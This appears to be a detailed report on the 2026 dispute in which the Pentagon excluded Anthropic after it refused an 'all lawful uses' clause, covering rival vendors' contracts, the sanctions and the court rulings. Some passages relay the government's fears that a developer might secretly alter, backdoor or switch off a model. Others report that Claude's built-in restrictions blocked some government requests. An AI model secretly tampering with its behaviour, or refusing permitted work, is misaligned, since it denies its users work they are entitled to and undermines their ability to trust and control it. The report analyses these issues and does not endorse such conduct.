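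The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Together, the two provisions state only what Google would prefer. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). His judgment seems right if the reports are complete, though a classified section could contain other terms.

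Google also agreed to help adjust its model's safety settings and filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept control of its own. This may matter more than the difference in contract language, because filters can block a request without anyone having to notice a breach and complain. Google's commitment also goes further than the "minimal refusal rates" clause that OpenAI says it turned down. Google's public account was much milder, with a spokesperson mentioning logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defense of critical infrastructure.

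In February of that year, Google left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, Tom's Hardware reports. The Pentagon still signed the classified agreement with Google two months later. Google's withdrawal evidently did not bring the punishment that Anthropic received for limiting how the military could use a product the military already had.

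Some Google employees opposed the April deal, and the company answered in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Google could now argue that its competitors had accepted the same language and that refusing it carried serious legal and business risks. Google had neither argument during the Maven protest in 2018, and it gained the second only because the government made an example of Anthropic.

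xAI had agreed to classified use of Grok by February 23, the day before Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the terms, which Fortune describes as similar to Google's. xAI had no general restriction on military work, so it probably had little to concede. The agreement was still useful to the Pentagon, because Hegseth could tell Anthropic truthfully that other vendors had accepted what it was refusing.

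### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The only condition on use in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is "lawful operational use".

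Only three of the eight companies were frontier developers in the sense that OpenAI and Google are, so the group did not amount to eight alternatives to Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply cloud computing, and Nvidia is chiefly a chip maker that also releases open-weight models. Reflection, a startup, had not yet publicly released any model, and Warren asked why the department had chosen it. Amazon, whose cloud had made Claude available on classified networks, also accepted the clause that Anthropic had refused.

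The department said it wanted to avoid depending on one vendor. It also praised developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", apparently alluding to Anthropic's absence from the deals. Officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections, according to a New York Times report that Warren cites. She asked Hegseth for the full contracts, and whether any of the eight companies had received narrower terms than the Pentagon offered Anthropic in February. When she wrote, the department had told Congress nothing about the terms except the lawful-use requirement.

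| Developer | Limits in the contract | Safeguards kept in the model | Who decides in a dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage policy barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Refusals trained in before delivery; no power to block requests afterwards | Anthropic could allege a breach but could not see one | Refused to drop the two limits; excluded |
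| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes"; a conditional limit on autonomous weapons and a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance (published text) | "Full discretion" over safety systems, cloud only (company's description) | OpenAI says it may terminate after a breach; the published text names no arbiter | Classified agreement in February 2026; joined GenAI.mil in August |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose"; states that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons need human oversight (press reports) | Adjusts settings and filters at the government's request (press reports) | The government; Google has no veto | First on GenAI.mil in December 2025; classified agreement in April 2026 |
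| xAI | Terms similar to Google's (press reports) | Not public | Not public | Classified agreement in February 2026; joined GenAI.mil in August |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" (Pentagon's description) | Not public | Not public | Classified agreements in May 2026 |

GenAI.mil, where the dispute started, had more than 1.3 million users by May. Vincent reports that officials had meant to offer Claude there too, but the dispute ended that plan.

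### OpenAI's safeguards under the June memorandum

The president's June memorandum may have made OpenAI's position less secure, because its rule against companies disabling AI systems also covers any power to "prevent use" of them. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the rule a demand for no "kill switches" and argues that it must be read in light of the conflict with Anthropic. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

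The law firm's reading is plausible, but the memorandum never mentions usage policies. It covers what a company is capable of doing, and a contract clause doesn't make a company capable of switching anything off. A classifier that the developer runs and updates, and that can block a soldier's request, comes much closer to giving it that capability. Read literally, the new rule therefore conflicts most with the safeguards that OpenAI presented as stronger than Anthropic's.

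The Pentagon could avoid the conflict by approving OpenAI's updates in advance, since the memorandum allows changes that the government knows about and accepts. It could also ask OpenAI to hand over control of the filters, as Google reportedly agreed to do in part. Warren asked in July whether OpenAI's terms had changed since it published them in February, and no answer is public.

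## How the government excluded Anthropic after it refused

The Pentagon could have dropped Anthropic under ordinary federal procurement rules, which let an agency stop work on a contract, end it for the government's convenience, or tell a contractor to use a different supplier. An agency that considers a company unfit for government work can also debar it after giving it notice and a chance to respond. In its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., Anthropic (2026) accepted that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms.

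In the week after Anthropic refused, the government went much further than ordinary cancellation. With cancellation alone, Anthropic would have lost its CDAO agreement and the military users it reached through Palantir.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Who had to comply | Legal basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | President Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Every federal agency | None |
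| February 27, 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | No statute named |
| March 3 | Supply chain risk designation for national security systems | Pentagon buyers and their contractors on those systems | Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. 3252) |
| March 3 | Supply chain risk designation for information technology more broadly | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. 4713), with its emergency exception |
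| March 5 or 6 | Order to remove Claude within 180 days | Pentagon offices, and contractors through their contracts | The designations |

### The ultimatum of February 24

At a meeting with Anthropic, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. This account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Alternatively, he would compel the company under the Defense Production Act. According to Heck, he never said Claude was unsafe or insecure.

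The threats to exclude Anthropic and to compel it imply contradictory judgments about the company, but they make sense together as bargaining tactics. Exclusion would punish Anthropic for refusing, and compulsion might put Claude in autonomous weapons anyway, so a company that believed both threats had little to gain by holding out.

The threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act was probably weaker than the threat to exclude it. The Act is mainly a way to make companies accept and fill orders, and Anthropic was already willing to sell. The government would have had to show that it could also force a company to drop its contract terms, which is a much less familiar use of the law. If Claude had then refused some of the newly permitted requests, the Pentagon would have needed an unwilling Anthropic to train a new model, work that the Pentagon later said it could not trust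 the company to do.

The government never invoked the act, but its announcements three days later kept part of the threat. Trump warned Anthropic to be helpful during a six-month phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences", and Hegseth wrote that the company would keep serving the department during that period. Amodei had already offered to help with such a transition.

### The president's order and Hegseth's boycott

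Trump posted his order banning the government from using Anthropic on Truth Social about an hour before the company's deadline, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Amodei had publicly refused the day before, so there was little doubt about the outcome, but the order left Anthropic with much less reason to change its mind in the remaining hour.

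The order covered civilian agencies that had no dispute with Anthropic over weapons, and Trump wrote that the government would never do business with the company again. A punishment puts the most pressure on a company that can end it by giving in, so the order makes more sense as a warning to other developers than as a way to bargain with Anthropic.

Hegseth posted his own statement just after the deadline. He announced the supply chain risk designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a shipping company that carries some military freight from using Claude to answer customer emails. Amazon, which sells cloud computing to the Pentagon, would have had to stop offering Claude to anyone.

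Anthropic replied that evening that federal law did not permit such a ban and that the designation was "legally unsound", according to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*. The company was right about the ban, at least under Section 3252, which gives the defense secretary no power over contractors' unrelated business.

In March the Justice Department defended a much narrower exclusion than the one in Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary, the government's lawyers told the court that the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon project. They said contractors could go on using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under an ordinary license to write software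 for a national security system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. By then many contractors had already acted on the wording of Hegseth's post.

### What the two statutes allow

Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of them the next day. On March 5 the Pentagon announced that the company and its products were a supply chain risk, "effective immediately", as Fortune (2026) reported. The Pentagon used two overlapping statutes that differ in scope.

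Section 3252 goes back to 2010, when Congress worried that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. The exclusion can extend to subcontractors. The secretary can use this power only to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, secretly give it harmful functions or otherwise subvert it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements".

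Before excluding anyone under Section 3252, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. In Anthropic's case, the only analysis came from Emil Michael, who held a different post and had been negotiating with the company. Neither his memorandum nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed which milder measures the department had considered, although canceling the contract was an obvious one.

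Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Anthropic, when Congress passed the act it was thinking of a Russian cybersecurity company and of Chinese telecommunications firms that it suspected of helping their government spy. Any federal agency can use Section 4713, and it covers far more technology than Section 3252 does, including cloud services and systems that handle sensitive unclassified information.

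Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a supplier that fails a security qualification or a risk evaluation, find a supplier unfit for a contract because of supply chain risk, or bar a supplier from working as a subcontractor. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade associations filed in the Washington case, describes these powers. An agency may use them for a single purchase or a class of purchases. Hegseth used all of them at once, against all of Anthropic's products and for every Pentagon purchase that the law covers.

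An agency normally has to give the supplier 30 days' notice and a chance to respond. Hegseth skipped both steps under an exception for emergencies. Anthropic objected that the Pentagon had known about its restrictions for more than a year, was still negotiating with it, and wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months. In the Pentagon's favor, the country was at war with Iran, and a failure of Claude could have been more dangerous than in peacetime. But the military was using Claude in that war and didn't plan to stop immediately, so it is hard to see what 30 days' notice would have endangered.

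Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no earlier designation under Section 4713. The only publicly known use of the wider 2018 act was against a Russian-backed Swiss company.

Section 4713 matters more to contractors than Section 3252 because nearly all federal contracts already contain a clause that puts its exclusions into effect. The clause covers anything a company uses to perform the contract, so a programmer who used Claude to write code for the Pentagon might have been in breach under Section 4713 even if the government's reading of Section 3252 allowed it. The California court suspended the Section 3252 designation on March 26, but the Section 4713 designation stayed in force, so a cautious contractor still had good reason not to use Claude for Pentagon work.

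### Michael's memorandum of March 2

The government's whole case for calling Anthropic a risk was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote three days after the two posts. The Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before then.

Michael argued on technical grounds that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He also worried about "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic has no access to a deployed model, and the government stopped defending in court the claim that the company could interfere during operations.

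The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivery to suit the company's moral judgments. This worry is more serious, because a company that thinks a use is wrong could train its model to avoid it, and the Pentagon's tests of each new model can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models of its kind.

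The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms rather than argue about them in public. The government's argument is also hard to reconcile with its ultimatum, because Hegseth was ready to accept Anthropic's signature on February 27, which would have done nothing to reduce the risk of secret tampering.

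Michael described the loss of trust as gradual. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" business negotiation became an unacceptable threat because of Anthropic's contract demands, its use of the talks for publicity and its "increasingly hostile" manner in the press. The last reason he listed was the executive's question about a use of Claude during active operations.

Most of these complaints are weak. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years while it praised Claude, and both sides had aired the dispute in public.

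The complaint about the operation is the easiest to sympathize with, because a commander who hears that a supplier is asking questions about a mission may well wonder whether that supplier will support the next one. But a second supplier would have addressed that worry about reliability, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its technology in the operation.

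The government later cited Amodei's angry memo to his staff as further evidence of hostility. A news site published the memo on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determinations, and nothing suggests that he had seen it when he signed.

In an April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, the D.C. Circuit called Anthropic's refusal the "impetus" for the Section 4713 determination. The California court gave more weight to Anthropic's public statements. On either view, the Pentagon was responding to what Anthropic had done or said, not to a security problem it had already discovered.

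### The order to remove Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Pentagon offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. The California court dated the order March 5. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives the date as March 6 and reports that offices had to remove the products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Offices also had to drop Anthropic from the lists and marketplaces the department uses to buy technology.

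The order applied to all present and future contracts with the defense industry. On its face, this went further than the Justice Department's reading of Section 3252 in court that month. The Pentagon also canceled its own contracts with Anthropic (according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), which was the only step in the sequence that any dissatisfied customer might have taken.

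On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Civilian agencies cut off Claude within days

Civilian agencies, which had less to replace, moved faster. On the evening of Trump's post or soon after, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the platform where it offers AI tools to other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the agency that oversees federal housing finance announced that it was ending all use of Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" and to remove the company as a subcontractor.

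On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize Claude. By the end of the following week, the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access pending further guidance. The Department of Health and Human Services, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Department of Homeland Security, NASA and parts of the Commerce Department also cut off or restricted Claude around this time. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, issued stop-work orders to Anthropic and told its teams to pause any work it funded that used the company's AI.

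Not every agency acted, and Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence against the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the National Endowment for the Arts.

The response of the agencies that did act shows how much leverage a president has over a company's government business, even when he cites no law. None of these agencies is known to have found a fault in Claude that week. Anthropic probably lost little income at first, since it had offered its models to agencies for $1 each the previous August. It mainly lost the chance to turn those agencies into paying customers.

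### Business customers and the revenue forecast

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with what the company described to the court as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it. Investors raised similar concerns. The number of customer inquiries shows that the government had alarmed companies well beyond the defense business, but Anthropic did not say how many of those customers left.

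Anthropic forecast that the full sanctions would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been ten times the ceiling on its CDAO agreement. If the forecast was roughly right, the government had much more power over Anthropic through its ability to scare off other customers, or forbid them from buying, than through what the Pentagon itself paid.

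The forecast calls for some caution because Anthropic made it in a lawsuit, where a large estimate of harm helped its case. The range of 50 to 100 percent also suggests that the company did not know how its customers would react. The forecast assumed that every sanction would take full effect, but the California court suspended most of them on March 26, less than a month after the posts, so the effect of a full boycott is unknown.

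Anthropic's revenue kept growing. The government cited news reports of growth in April and June as proof that Anthropic had suffered no real stigma, but the court gave them little weight because they covered a period after the injunction. Benjamin Todd's combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that by July Anthropic was taking in tens of billions of dollars a year, up from less than $5 billion in mid-2025.

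This growth shows that the sanctions the government actually imposed did not cripple Anthropic. The forecast could still have been right, because a company growing that quickly could lose several billion dollars of business and set records anyway. Anthropic did lose Pentagon business, but no figure for the loss appears to be public.

### Other companies pay for the dispute

Defense contractors reacted before the legal position was clear. By March 3, a day before Anthropic received its formal notices, Reuters was reporting that Lockheed Martin and other contractors would probably remove the company's technology. Capital Brief quoted the investor Harstrick, whose start-ups were already replacing Claude. He said most of them worked on large defense contracts and so were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements".

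This caution was sensible because a start-up that misread the rules could lose the contract it depended on, while replacing Claude required some extra engineering. Hegseth's post had a poor legal basis, but it could still change what companies did because few contractors had any reason to test it themselves.

According to the trade associations' brief of April 22, their members lost contracts, re-engineered products, and spent weeks working out what social media posts and changing official statements required of them. The associations had reason to stress the damage because they wanted to limit agencies' power over their members, but their account fits what the start-ups were doing.

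They also warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government business was worth the risk. If many decided it was not, the Pentagon would have fewer suppliers to play off against one another and less leverage. The largest companies have shown little sign of reconsidering so far, since eight of them agreed in May to supply classified networks. A small software firm that cannot afford a year in court may judge the risk differently.

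Some people at rival developers supported Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the sanctions would discourage the people who understand AI best from openly discussing its dangers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief in the Washington case.

### The label stands and the Pentagon stops using Claude

On August 27 the California court struck down the Section 3252 designation. A few days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We trust Anthropic", and added that the company had done what the administration asked. Michael contradicted him on September 3, posting that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the Pentagon and the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

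Michael was relying on Section 4713. Vincent reports that at a defense conference a week later, Michael called the Washington case the more important of the two and said the label remained because that court had not suspended it. It is unclear what Lutnick thought Anthropic had done, since the company is not known to have accepted the Pentagon's clause. Curi notes that after friction over Amodei, Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in its dealings with the White House. That may have improved relations with other officials, but it did not change the Pentagon's position.

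By then the 180 days had run out, and about a tenth of the military's classified AI work was still on Claude. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The department had aimed to stop by the end of August but needed longer because Claude was built into several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Several people told the BBC that the military had used Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. If they are right, the military kept using Claude for seven months after Hegseth declared the risk too urgent to give Anthropic 30 days' notice.

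## What the courts allowed the Pentagon to do

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, 2026, and the two courts reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that most of the government's measures against the company were illegal. On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under a different statute. Nobody in either case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its AI vendors, but the parties disagreed about what else it may do to a vendor that turns down its terms.

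### Why there were two cases

Anthropic could not bring all its claims in one court, because Congress set up separate routes for challenging actions under the two statutes the Pentagon had used. A company can challenge a designation under Section 3252, the narrower statute on national security systems, in a district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agencies' decisions. Only the D.C. Circuit may review an exclusion under Section 4713, the broader statute, and the company petitions that court without going before a trial judge first.

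Each court therefore reviewed a different part of the dispute. Lin reviewed President Trump's order to every agency, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the Section 3252 designation, which *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) described as unprecedented. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Section 4713 exclusion. The angriest official statements were among the acts Lin had to judge but were background for the appeals court.

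Lin suspended all three measures on March 26, 17 days after Anthropic sued. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case, though it agreed to speed the case up. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

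By the May 19 hearing, the court seemed likely to side with the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, harshly criticized Hegseth's decision. In April, 15 groups had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, among them former service secretaries, 149 former judges and a group of Catholic theologians. The Pentagon received one supporting brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute.

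### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin began with the First Amendment, which bars the government from punishing protected speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that it engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

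The government argued that the case involved only a contract position, not speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had argued in public about the limits of military AI, and the Supreme Court protects statements on public issues even when they come up in contract talks. The government did not contest that its measures would discourage others from speaking. Lin relied mainly on what officials had written as evidence of motive. In a post, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and its "corporate virtue-signaling". Emil Michael's memorandum, the government's written case for the designation, listed the company's behavior in the press among the reasons its risk had grown.

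The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this for two reasons. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and nobody mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the newspapers. The government also now said it feared secret tampering whatever the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have saved itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

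The second reason is probably the weakest step in her ruling, because Hegseth's ultimatum, issued two days before Amodei's public refusal, made the designation depend on the contract term, not on whether the company kept quiet. The dispute was already public by then, but a company that had refused politely and privately might well have received the same designation.

The scale of the measures is better evidence for Lin's view. A dispute over one clause explains why the Pentagon would drop a supplier, but not why the housing finance agency also had to stop using Claude or why a defense contractor could not use it in its private business. The government had to justify all of these measures, and the dispute justified only a small part of them.

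### Choosing a vendor and punishing one

The government has more freedom to react to the speech of its own employees and contractors than to the speech of the public. Courts balance the speaker's rights against the government's interest in running its operations, under a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). The government wanted Lin to use this test, which is easier for it to meet.

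Lin held that the *Pickering* test applies only when the government uses its contractual power, for instance by ending a contract or declining to award one. The government had instead used its sovereign power against Anthropic, the power to command and punish, which no ordinary customer has. It had permanently barred the company from every agency and ordered private firms to stop unrelated dealings with it. It had also made a public example of Anthropic, presumably as a warning to other AI companies and defense contractors, and Lin regarded deterring third parties as a form of regulation. At the hearing, the government's lawyer conceded that the test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending contractual relationships.

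A rough test of the distinction is whether a large private customer could have done the same thing. A carmaker can stop buying from a software company and tell its parts suppliers to keep that company's software out of its cars, but it can't forbid those suppliers to use the software in their own payroll departments. By this standard, Hegseth's boycott was clearly an exercise of sovereign power. The Section 4713 exclusion is harder to classify, because it mostly concerns what goes into the Pentagon's own purchases but also comes with an official finding that the supplier endangers national security.

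Lin also applied the *Pickering* test, in case a higher court disagreed with her, and the government still lost. The measures went much further than necessary to reduce a hypothetical risk of tampering. Officials had also kept treating Anthropic as a possible partner. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports.

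Lin also asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not give a yes or no answer. She wrote that precedent had already settled the question, so even the government's power over its own contracts has some limits.

### No warning and no sabotage

Lin's second ground was the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. Damage to a reputation triggers this protection only when combined with the loss of a legal right. Her oldest example was a 1971 Supreme Court case about a law that let officials post the names of "excessive" drinkers and banned liquor sales to the people named. Her newest was a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice before listing it as a Chinese military company. Anthropic had lost the right to be considered for government work,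 as distinct from a right to win it.

The government may sometimes act first and hear objections later. For example, warning a group suspected of financing terrorism would give it time to move its money. Lin found no comparable urgency here, since the Pentagon itself decides when to install each new version of Claude. Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and if warned, the company could have corrected that mistake in a short letter.

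Section 3252 defines a risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". Lin read this as describing covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government argued that a supplier this hostile might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin accepted that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions about such risks, but she found nothing to connect stubborn bargaining with covert sabotage.

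The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law requires. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office the job of assessing AI suppliers, which the department's rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin replied that nobody had amended the rules. The government called its procedural errors harmless, but she disagreed because Congress had required these steps instead of the usual hearing for contractors.

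Lin found signs that the official reasons were a pretext. On March 17, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he wrote only about the risk in future updates. The government wrote all its documents supporting the designation after Hegseth announced it. The only other supporting document was a vendor's report, which Lin said contained no evidence of the supposed risks.

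Hegseth's boycott was the easiest part of the case, since the government conceded that no statute authorized it. The government still refused to withdraw the post and asked Lin to treat it as having no legal effect. She struck it down because the Pentagon could enforce it informally, by denying further contracts to companies that ignored it. Her ruling doesn't entirely prevent this, because a contracting officer who still wants to please Hegseth can choose another bidder and give a different reason.

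### What Anthropic lost, and what the Pentagon could still do

Anthropic lost outright on one of its five claims, that the president has no power to order every agency to stop using a company's products. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement statutes only in passing, and that exceeding a statute is not by itself a constitutional violation. That left the order unlawful because it punished speech and came without notice. A president might be able to give a similar order with notice and for a reason other than punishing speech.

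The company also lost part of a claim that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority. It won against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department, but lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps. All its claims failed against the few agencies it could not show had taken part.

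Lin left the Pentagon free to use other developers' models and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She had already stated in her March order that it did not require the military to use Claude, and she did not change that in her August ruling. She noted that the ordinary rules for debarring contractors can also restrict subcontractors. But she refused to pause the new injunction for even seven days, because the government had been under the earlier one for five months without showing that it caused harm.

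Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected the next day that Lin had given too little weight to "operational uncertainty". He argued that an AI vendor on which a mission depends should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Thayer had taken the Pentagon's side in the other case, but his point is serious because commanders need to know whether a tool will work, and a supplier's good intentions in limiting it hardly matter to them.

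Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon avoid that uncertainty by buying another product, so Thayer's objection doesn't justify the boycott or the order to civilian agencies. The objection is stronger for subcontractors, because the Pentagon buys many products without choosing the software inside them. If it wants Claude out of all of them, it needs a rule that binds its contractors. Debarment might provide one, but Section 4713 does so more directly.

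### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Rao joined it. Section 4713 defines a supply chain risk more broadly than Section 3252 does. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that the risk can come from "any person", not just an adversary, who might "manipulate" how a product is built or works and so "deny" users some of what it does. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, so a soldier can't use it for them. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary. Katsas was willing to assume that the company had "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

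He relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). He also relied on Michael's memorandum, which cited Anthropic's refusal to allow all lawful uses and its ability to change the model's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The memorandum also cited the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation. The company suggested this was a misunderstanding, but press reports it had put into the record said it had raised concerns with Palantir about the operation against Maduro.

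Anthropic's strongest point was that it has no "kill switch" and cannot access or change a model after delivery. Katsas answered that the military will need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. The Pentagon, he wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a good answer because an old model soon falls behind, but it leaves out the Pentagon's own tests of each new version, which Lin thought the government had given no reason to distrust.

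The majority also accepted that Hegseth had no milder option. It held that he could make a "clean break" without examining every use of Claude by every contractor. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, had pointed out after the May hearing that the Pentagon chose a rarely used statute instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The clean break was faster for the Pentagon, but it moved much of the cost to contractors.

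The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech but found that it had not caused the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favored more regulation of AI. Lin had focused mostly on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which was much closer to the sanctions in time and subject than the company's general support for regulation. The Pentagon could still have objected to that criticism even if it didn't mind the company's support for regulation.

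Hegseth skipped the 30 days' notice that Section 4713 normally requires. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The majority reasoned that since Anthropic's arguments had failed once, making them earlier would not have helped, so it did not need to decide whether Hegseth had a good reason to skip the notice. It rejected the constitutional claim because the need for speed allowed the Pentagon to hear Anthropic after excluding it.

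This is hard to reconcile with Lin's view that a hearing before the decision might have changed it. Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was "final", and by June his department had signed up eight other companies for its classified networks. Few officials would reverse themselves at that point. In the majority's favor, Anthropic was able to make its case, and there is little sign that Hegseth would have found it more persuasive in March.

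### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson read the same definition and came to the opposite conclusion. Section 4713 lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she thought it should cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, but this contradicts her own words, and its summary probably left out a "not" by mistake.

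She also worried about the next company. Whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk a designation of its own.

Henderson has the better reading of the text. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. OpenAI, which says it kept "full discretion" over its safety systems in its agreement with the Pentagon, would fit the definition at least as well as Anthropic. If the definition covers every supplier, the choice of which to exclude depends on little except the secretary's own judgment.

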